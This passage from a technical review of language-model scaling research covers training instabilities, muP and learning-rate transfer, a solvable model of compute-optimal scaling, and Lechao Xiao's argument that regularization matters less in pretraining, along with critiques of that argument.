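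The team also used smaller models to predict a training failure in a larger one. In their runs, training diverged whenever the largest attention logit passed about 10,000. A curve fitted to the smaller models implied that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass that value at a learning rate of 0.01 without QK-norm. They trained the model, and it diverged with a largest logit close to the prediction. To test whether large logits themselves harm training, they forced the logits to fixed values in a network with 10 million parameters, and the loss began to worsen at about 1,000.

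Trends in small models revealed another problem in Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so the size of a step depends mainly on the learning rate. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a tiny number, epsilon, to the divisor, usually $10^{-8}$. In larger models the gradients shrink towards epsilon, and the steps become too small. Lowering epsilon to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model. These experiments concern slow divergence, and sudden spikes in the loss can have other causes.

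QK-norm has since become common in large language models, according to *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026). The small language model *IMU-1* (2026) uses it and cites Wortsman and colleagues on logit growth. QK-norm does not completely solve the problem. During the development of *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), NVIDIA's model for tabular data, learned factors applied after the normalization kept growing, and the released version has none on the queries and keys.

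Researchers have also looked for replacements for QK-norm. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) limits the learning rates of the query and key weights. In short runs on one architecture, this method trained about 10% faster than QK-norm with comparable stability. The paper called QK-norm unsuitable for latent attention, which stores compressed keys to save memory, but *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) later adapted it to that design. In image models, *QUEST* (2026) found that training can be stable without normalizing both queries and keys. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* objects that the lengths of the query and key vectors carry information about which tokens matter. Its alternative reached a lower loss than QK-norm in models with 190 million to 7 billion parameters.

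*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that sensitivity to training settings falls with scale, which seems to contradict the 2023 result from Wortsman and colleagues. But the 2026 paper leaves out the worst 15% of runs to exclude those that diverged, while Wortsman and colleagues counted failures. Both results can be true if large models fail more easily at extreme settings but depend less on the exact choice among settings that work.

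### Parameterizations and learning-rate transfer

The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one, and searching for it again at full size takes a lot of compute. A parameterization is a rule for how three quantities in each layer change with the width $n$: the variance of the starting weights, a fixed multiplier on the layer's output, and the learning rate. If the rule is right, engineers can tune a small model and reuse the result on a large one.

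When a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs of size about one, an Adam step with learning rate $\eta$ moves each of its $n$ weights by about $\eta$. If the moves line up with the inputs, the sum changes by about $n\eta$. If the moves are unrelated to the inputs, most of the changes cancel, leaving about $\sqrt n\,\eta$. To keep the change the same at every width, the learning rate must shrink as $1/n$ in the aligned case and as $1/\sqrt n$ in the unrelated case.

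Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced the maximal update parameterization, or muP, in 2021. It assumes the aligned case and is designed so that features change by the same amount at any network width, whereas the kernel stays fixed under the NTK scaling of the earlier theory. The table shows muP's prescriptions for Adam, with the multipliers absorbed into the weights, beside those for the standard parameterization. Entries show only the dependence on $n$.

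| Layer | Starting variance, muP | Starting variance, standard | Learning rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| Hidden | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |
| Output | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |

The only difference is that muP starts with smaller output weights. But most engineers who use the standard parameterization give every layer the same learning rate. The separate rates in the last column come from *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, in which Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) asked whether muP is necessary for transfer. Xiao is second of 11 authors on the paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

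The team trained tens of thousands of transformers, combining four parameterizations with three optimizers and more than a dozen learning rates. The 14 model sizes ran from 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters. They also measured the alignment between weights and inputs, which lay between the two extreme cases and changed a great deal during training.

For the main comparison, they tuned one constant for each type of layer at a width of 1,024 and reused these constants at every size. The table gives the loss of the largest models under Adam. The last column gives the exponent of the power law relating the best remaining learning rate to width after this tuning, so zero means perfect transfer.

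| Parameterization | One learning rate | Separate rates | Separate rates, tuned constants | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 | −0.05 |
| NTK | 2.592 | 2.615 | 2.591 | −0.02 |
| muP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 | −0.06 |
| Mean-field | 2.638 | 2.630 | 2.633 | 0.26 |

Over a 128-fold increase in width, an exponent of −0.05 lowers the best learning rate by about a fifth, while the mean-field exponent raises it about 3.5-fold. Everett and colleagues traced much of this to Adam's epsilon. They concluded that all four parameterizations allow transfer, and that the standard one gives better models than muP. A standard model with 15.3 billion parameters had a lower loss than the muP model with 26.8 billion. Earlier comparisons had favoured muP because they gave separate learning rates and tuned constants to muP but not to the standard parameterization.

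The paper also introduced Adam-atan2, a variant of Adam without epsilon. It replaces the division in each step with the two-argument arctangent, which is defined even when both arguments are zero.

It is less certain how far these results apply to ordinary training. Every model in the main experiments was trained on about 6.6 billion tokens, which is only a quarter of a token per parameter for the largest model. The team's additional tests suggested that the learning rate should fall faster with width under compute-optimal training. The main experiments also omitted weight decay, which later work found important for transfer.

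*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) compares two forms of weight decay. The usual form shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, the learning rate times the decay strength, so lowering the learning rate also weakens the decay. The independent form shrinks it by $\lambda$ alone. In longer runs, muP transferred the learning rate well only with the independent form, which Wortsman and colleagues had already found to reduce sensitivity to the learning rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise describes muP's transfer as effective mainly early in training unless engineers adjust the weight decay. These findings support Everett and colleagues' view that muP is not the whole explanation, but also mean their own learning-rate rules may be incomplete for long runs.

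### A solvable model of compute-optimal training

Hoffmann and colleagues found their rule by fitting curves to experimental results. In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (NeurIPS 2024), Paquette, Xiao and colleagues asked when such a rule can be derived mathematically. Xiao is third of the four authors, after Elliot and Courtney Paquette, and the paper lists him and Pennington as equal contributors.

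Their model is a linear regression with three parameters. The data complexity $\alpha$ makes the $j$th input coordinate vary on the scale $j^{-\alpha}$. The target complexity $\beta$ gives that coordinate the weight $j^{-\beta}$ in the correct answer. The model size $d$ is the number of adjustable weights, each of which multiplies a random mixture of all the coordinates. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which here takes each step on fresh examples, so data never run out. After $r$ steps the loss behaves like a sum of four terms:

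$$r^{-\sigma_1}+d^{-\tau_1}+d^{-\tau_2}r^{-\sigma_2}+r^{-\sigma_3}.$$

The terms are, in order, the part of the target that training has not yet reached, the part that a model of size $d$ cannot represent, an error that the random mixing introduces and training removes slowly, and noise from using only a few examples per step. The exponents depend on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Only the first two terms have counterparts in the Chinchilla formula.

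Compute is proportional to $rd$, and the best split lies where two of the terms are equal. Which two they are separates the phases:

| Phase | Terms that balance | Best model size |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unlearned part and capacity | Varies, $C^{1/2}$ in one of three subphases |
| II | Unlearned part and mixing error | $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ |
| III | Noise and mixing error | $C^{1/2}$ |
| IV | Noise and either capacity or unlearned part | $C^{1/2}$ in one of two subphases |

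For example, $\alpha=1$ with $\beta$ somewhat above 1 lies in phase III. The noise falls as $r^{-3/2}$ and the mixing error as $d^{-1}r^{-1/2}$. These two terms stay balanced when $r$ and $d$ grow at the same rate, so $r$ and $d$ each grow as $C^{1/2}$ and the loss falls as $C^{-3/4}$. A compute budget 100 times larger should therefore be used to train a model ten times larger for ten times more steps, which reduces the loss about 32-fold.

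The square-root rule holds over much of the range of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and it agrees with the Chinchilla rule. That makes the rule less surprising, but a linear regression on artificial data cannot show why language models follow it. Paquette and colleagues also warned about measured scaling laws. In one test the fitted exponent of the loss was 0.648, close to the theoretical 0.643, but in others the exponents were still changing at the largest sizes they could reach in a day on one A100 graphics processor.

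In phases III and IV the noise of SGD limits progress, so a different optimizer might do better. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) explored momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) used the same regression model in work on schedules for language models. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured steeper exponents in random-feature regression for optimizers that rescale the slopes in different directions, but left open whether the gain carries over to large language models. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) fits one set of exponents to all optimizers and lets each optimizer multiply the effective model size and data by its own constants. This choice affects forecasts because an optimizer's advantage keeps growing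 with scale if its exponent is steeper, but stays equivalent to the same proportion of extra parameters and data if only the constants differ.

### Loss curves that coincide

A scaling law usually describes only the loss at the end of training. In a 2025 ICML paper, Shikai Qiu, Xiao and three colleagues found a regularity in the whole loss curve. The paper's contribution statement credits Xiao with first observing its main effect, supercollapse. Qiu ran most of the experiments and led the theory.

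The team trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on computer-generated images and on records of chess games, each for its compute-optimal length. They then rescaled every loss curve by

$$\ell(x)=\frac{L(x)-E}{L(1)-E},$$

where $x$ is the fraction of training completed and $E$ is the estimated floor. Suppose the floor is 2, and a small model has a loss of 2.8 halfway through training and 2.5 at the end. Its rescaled loss halfway is 1.6. If a larger model ends at 2.2, its loss halfway should be 2.32, because the rescaled curves of all sizes nearly coincide.

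The condition for compute-optimal training explains why. It keeps the data term and the size term of the scaling law in the fixed ratio $a/b$. With a constant learning rate, the rescaled curve is then

$$\ell(x)=\frac{1+(a/b)\,x^{-b}}{1+a/b},$$

which does not contain the model size. Lowering the learning rate during training changes the shape of the curve, but by nearly the same factor at every size. A simple model of gradient noise, with one fitted constant, predicted the curves for several learning-rate schedules, sizes and training lengths.

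With a constant learning rate, the rescaled curves differed between model sizes about as much as the original curves differed between runs of the same model with different random seeds. When the learning rate fell to zero, the difference between sizes dropped below this variation between seeds for up to the last half of training. Qiu and colleagues called this supercollapse. It occurs because each curve is divided by its own final value. A run whose loss is slightly high by chance late in training usually also ends with a slightly high loss, so the division cancels most of the random variation, and the small steps late in training add little more.

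Poor scaling choices break the match. In a fully connected network, the curves separated when the team used one learning rate for all widths instead of muP, even at small sizes where the final losses were almost identical. In the chess models, the team increased the training length as $N^{1.2}$ instead of the estimated optimum of $N^{1.02}$. This made the scaling law only slightly worse but clearly shifted the curves. Engineers can therefore use the match to find errors that don't show in the final loss, without repeating each run with many seeds. The test needs an accurate estimate of the floor, because a wrong one also separates the curves.

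These models were tiny by current standards, and most experiments changed only the width. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), from the chip company Cerebras, extended the result to Celerity, a competitive family of language models in which width, depth, batch size and weight decay changed together. The curves matched when all models had the same number of tokens per parameter and the best weight-decay settings for that number. Llama 2's curves do not match because its models differ in tokens per parameter. A mismatch can therefore reflect a deliberate choice, such as training a small model for longer to make it cheap to run. Within the Celerity family, where the recipe was fixed, departures from the common curve helped the developers locate numerical faults during large training runs.

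## The argument that regularization no longer guides pretraining

When Lee, Xiao and colleagues compared finite networks with their kernels in 2020, weight decay and large learning rates usually made the networks more accurate at classifying images. In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, which he posted in September 2024 and revised in February 2025, Xiao argued that these techniques may not carry over to pretraining language models. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers adapt it to follow instructions.

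### Why the generalization gap matters less

The test loss is the sum of the training loss and the generalization gap. Regularization usually shrinks the gap but raises the training loss. Suppose an image classifier has a training loss of 0.1 and a test loss of 1.0. A penalty that raises the training loss to 0.3 and cuts the gap from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the test loss to 0.8. For a language model with a training loss of 3.00 and a test loss of 3.01, closing the gap completely would lower the test loss by only 0.01.

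Xiao's next premise is that language models in pretraining are in this second position. A compute-optimal model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, more than it can fit closely, and it usually sees each text only once. Its loss on a new batch is therefore in effect a test loss. This keeps the gap between training and test loss close to zero, so the way to lower the test loss is to lower the training loss, with larger models and more data. Xiao describes this as a change of aim "from minimizing generalization error to reducing approximation error".

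Xiao uses "approximation error" to mean the training loss, which is unusual. In learning theory, the term normally means the lowest loss that any model of a given kind could reach. The actual training loss can be higher if the optimizer doesn't find that minimum. The difference matters here because the learning rate and batch size mainly affect how low the optimizer gets the loss, not what the model could represent.

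Xiao distinguishes three regimes by how the test loss changes as a model grows. In the U-shape regime of classical statistics, the test loss falls and then rises as the model starts to fit the noise in its training examples. In the second-descent regime, the model is already large enough to fit every training example exactly, and the test loss falls again as it grows further. Researchers call the combined pattern double descent. The peak between the two falls occurs because the data barely determine the fit, which also caused the peaks in Xiao's 2022 work on kernels. In the regime he calls "skydiving", the data are so much more complex than the model that training and test loss fall together, and the model never reaches the bottom of the U.

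Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argues that large networks don't need a new account of generalization, because double descent and the success of very large models fit long-standing theory, such as PAC-Bayes bounds, and are not peculiar to neural networks. This challenges the claim of a break with the past more than it challenges Xiao's arithmetic, since a theory of the generalization gap can be correct and still explain little when the gap is close to zero.

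### Tests of penalties, learning rates and batch sizes

L2 regularization adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 70.3% to 76.4%. Xiao then tried it on transformers with 151 million parameters, alongside weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly.

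The two methods are equivalent with plain gradient descent but not with Adam, which divides the whole gradient, including the slope of the L2 penalty, by the gradient's typical size. The penalty therefore has the least effect on the weights with the largest gradients.

| Setting | Loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.980 |
| L2 only | 2.975 |
| Weight decay only | 2.952 |
| Both | 2.983 |

The gain from L2 is too small to mean much. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of a 300-million-parameter model with different random seeds, and the losses had a standard deviation of about 0.008. L2's gain of 0.005 is smaller than that, though the comparison is rough because their models trained on repeated data. Weight decay's gain of 0.028 is more likely to be real. If there was almost no gap to close, weight decay must have lowered the training loss,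 so it was helping the optimizer rather than preventing overfitting. The test therefore casts doubt on the usual explanation for weight decay but is not a reason for engineers to drop it.

Large learning rates and small batches are considered forms of implicit regularization. Both make training noisier, and the noise is usually thought to steer training towards solutions that generalize well. Traditional advice therefore favours learning rates close to the largest stable value. In Xiao's language models, however, the plot of loss against learning rate was U-shaped, and the best rate was far below the stability limit. He acknowledged that Wortsman and colleagues, among others, had already observed this.

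He first reproduced the traditional effect of batch size by training on ImageNet for 100 passes. Smaller batches raised the training error and lowered the test error, as regularization should. He then trained language models with 19 million and 151 million parameters for their compute-optimal length, using batches of 16 to 1,024 sequences and trying 11 learning rates for each. The loss curve was again U-shaped, with higher loss for very small and very large batches. He used several random seeds only for the smaller model. He suggested that the noise of small batches might hinder optimization, but left the cause as an open question.

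Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, found a simpler cause for the poor results with small batches. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and a number called $\beta_2$ sets how much of the old average survives each step. Xiao had kept $\beta_2$ at 0.95, which halves the weight of an old gradient about every 13.5 steps. With sequences of 512 tokens, that is about 1.8 million tokens for a batch of 256 but only 110,000 for a batch of 16, so the average becomes much noisier. Marek and colleagues instead kept the half-life constant in tokens. When the batch size changes from $B$ to $B^*$, their rule is

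$$\beta_2^*=\beta_2^{\,B^*/B}.$$

Under this rule, reducing the batch size from 256 to 16 raises $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to about 0.997. When they repeated Xiao's 19-million-parameter experiment with the rule and no other new tuning, batches of 16 and 32 did as well as batches of 128 and 256. They concluded that his result was largely due to incomplete tuning.

The correction removes one of Xiao's tests but does not undermine his premise, because Marek and colleagues do not credit small batches with preventing overfitting. They suggest that language models stop training far from convergence, where many small steps are easier to get right than a few large ones. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Adam with one sequence per batch achieved a lower loss than a baseline with 512 sequences and standard published settings. When they tuned the learning rates of both in a model with 124 million parameters,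 the two performed equally well. They do not recommend such small batches in practice, because they leave much of the hardware idle.

### Scaling law crossovers

The second half of Xiao's paper is about a different danger of relying on small models. Two methods can reverse their ranking above a certain scale, which he calls a scaling law crossover. He gives three examples and measures their training compute in exaflops, used here as a unit of $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations.

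He began with six-layer transformers of width 128 to 6,144, all trained with a learning rate of 2/1024. The loss fell smoothly with size until a width of 3,072, at about 100 exaflops, where it spiked early in training and then recovered. QK-norm removed the spike. Setting the learning rate to $2/D$, where $D$ is the width, also prevented it, even without QK-norm. The two learning rates gave nearly identical losses up to a width of 1,024. Above that, $2/D$ was better, by a margin that grew with scale whether or not the models used QK-norm. The constant rate had been too high for wide models (six times $2/D$ at the largest width), and QK-norm alone would have hidden the problem.

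The next pair of recipes differed in weight decay. One used muP and the same decay per step at every width, with settings tuned at a width of 512. The other used a learning rate of $2/D$ and a decay that also fell as $1/D$. The muP recipe performed better in small models but worse in large ones.

Xiao's likely explanation is the length of training. A transformer of width $D$ with $L$ layers has about $12D^2L$ parameters, and compute-optimal training uses tokens in proportion to parameters. With a fixed depth and batch size, a model 12 times wider therefore takes 144 times as many steps. Total decay grows 144-fold under the constant rule but only 12-fold under the falling one. Consistent with this, the weights in the muP models were much smaller throughout training. Since the recipes also differ in parameterization, the experiment cannot show that weight decay caused the whole reversal.

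Xiao could not explain the third crossover. This time width and depth grew together, and the new recipe made three changes to a baseline:

- It used a gated activation function and wider layers inside each block.
- It quadrupled the weight decay.
- It normalized the gradients by their typical size before passing them to the optimizer.

In small models, the new recipe had a lower loss than the baseline and was less sensitive to the learning rate, but the baseline overtook it at 200 to 300 exaflops.

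He also checked whether the smaller runs could have predicted this. For each recipe he fitted the curve

$$L(f)=af^{\,b}+c$$

to five models trained with up to 40 exaflops, where $f$ is the compute. The fitted curves crossed at 4,000 to 5,000 exaflops, more than ten times too late. A crossing point is especially hard to predict because the two curves are almost parallel. Suppose the gap between them closes by 0.001 each time the compute doubles. An error of just 0.004 in the predicted gap then moves the crossing by four doublings, or a factor of 16.

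Xiao thinks crossovers are probably unavoidable. Developers have to decide how width, depth, the number of tokens, the batch size, the learning rate and the weight decay should grow with compute. If a rule is not the best at every budget, another rule can in principle outperform it at some larger budget, as the Chinchilla rule for splitting compute outperformed Kaplan's. This argument is correct but fairly weak, because it shows that a better rule probably exists, not that any two methods being compared are likely to switch rank.

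*DataDecide* (2025) ranked training datasets by the results of small models and found that the ranking usually held for larger ones, "implying relatively little crossover occurs". Eight ways of extrapolating scaling laws did no better than ranking by small-model results. But a comparison of datasets can keep the training method the same, so a badly scaled learning rate may harm all the candidates about equally. Xiao's first two crossovers, by contrast, came from differences in scaling rules.

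*Small-Scale Experiments* attributes much of the unreliability of small models to poor tuning. No scaling law was visible with 4 random settings per model size, and the fitted law was accurate only with 256. Even with 256, estimates of the floor, the constant $c$ in Xiao's formula, varied widely between samples. This matters because comparisons extrapolated to much larger scales depend mostly on the floors.

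The paper's own test compared two positions for a transformer's normalization layers, before or after each block's main operation. The fitted curves predicted that the "after" design would eventually win if each design had its own floor, but that the "before" design would stay ahead if the two shared one. A forecast crossover can therefore depend entirely on an assumption about the floor, and Xiao's fits estimated three constants from only five points.

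### Comparing models too large to train twice

Researchers normally compare methods by training a model with each and testing the models on held-out data. This becomes impractical when one training run uses most of the available budget. Xiao's example is the simple question of whether to cap the size of the gradient at 1 or 2 when training a model with 100 billion parameters, which would be extremely expensive to answer directly.

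He does not claim to have a solution. Extrapolation failed in his own test, although he notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed accurate predictions over a 1,000-fold or even 10,000-fold increase in compute, under conditions that remain unclear. Transferring settings from small models can find a good learning rate for a given design, but it does not show which architecture, optimizer or dataset is better. muP also deals mainly with growth in width, while real models grow in several ways at once.

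That leaves what he calls climbing the scaling ladder, which means testing an idea at larger and larger sizes until a crossover appears or the researchers are confident enough to bet on it. He estimates that evaluating one idea may take days or weeks, more than 100 graphics processors and a group of researchers. He concludes that rigorous tests of existing ideas at scale deserve at least as much credit as new ideas tested on small models. Researchers can reject a good idea because they tuned it poorly, or accept a bad one because they compared it with a weak baseline. His own result on small batches later became an example of the first mistake. He also warns that a field that selects for success at small scale may overlook methods that need scale, and cites the vision transformer, an image model that excels on large datasets but is less impressive on small ones.

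If Xiao is right about the cost, few university groups can take part in this work. *Small-Scale Experiments* gives more reason for optimism. A single compute-optimal run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters, so researchers can tune small models thoroughly and study how a design behaves as it grows. The method is meant for changes to the model, not to the data.

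Xiao's warning also applies to his own evidence. He compared L2 and weight decay on models with 151 million parameters, and by his reasoning the ranking could change at larger sizes. His crossover experiments used up to roughly 1,000 exaflops of compute, while training Chinchilla took about 590,000.

These are views about how to do machine-learning research. Xiao has no known public statement on AI timelines, risk, alignment or governance.

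### When data run short

Xiao limits his claims to pretraining with plentiful data. In post-training, when developers adapt a pretrained model to follow instructions, there are fewer tokens than parameters, and preventing overfitting is important. He also thinks pretraining could return to the U-shape or second-descent regime, where "traditional wisdom may regain relevance", if computing power keeps growing while the supply of good text does not.

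Kim and colleagues created that situation on purpose. They cite estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by only 3%. To imitate a shortage of text, they trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, extra passes kept lowering the training loss, but after a point the loss on unseen text rose and the generalization gap reappeared. Larger models helped only up to a point, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

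Much stronger weight decay solved the problem. The best value was 0.8 for the smallest model, which had 150 million parameters, and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for the two largest. When weight decay, learning rate and number of passes were tuned together, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43. The best loss without the stronger decay was 3.75. Larger models were useful in these experiments only with enough regularization, whereas Xiao presents scaling up as the strategy that replaced regularization.

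Averaging the outputs of separately trained models lowered the estimated floor further, to 3.17. This worked best when each model was trained with about half the weight decay and twice as many passes as a model meant to be used alone, so each one overfitted more. All these floors are extrapolations, and Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on datasets of at most 1.6 billion tokens.

Later work has found other ways to get more from scarce text. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), randomly masking parts of the input improves on strong weight decay alone. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that batch size also has a substantial effect when models train on the same data many times, and that reshuffling how texts are packed into sequences on each pass helps. The best settings can require too many consecutive steps to be practical for a developer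 with a deadline.
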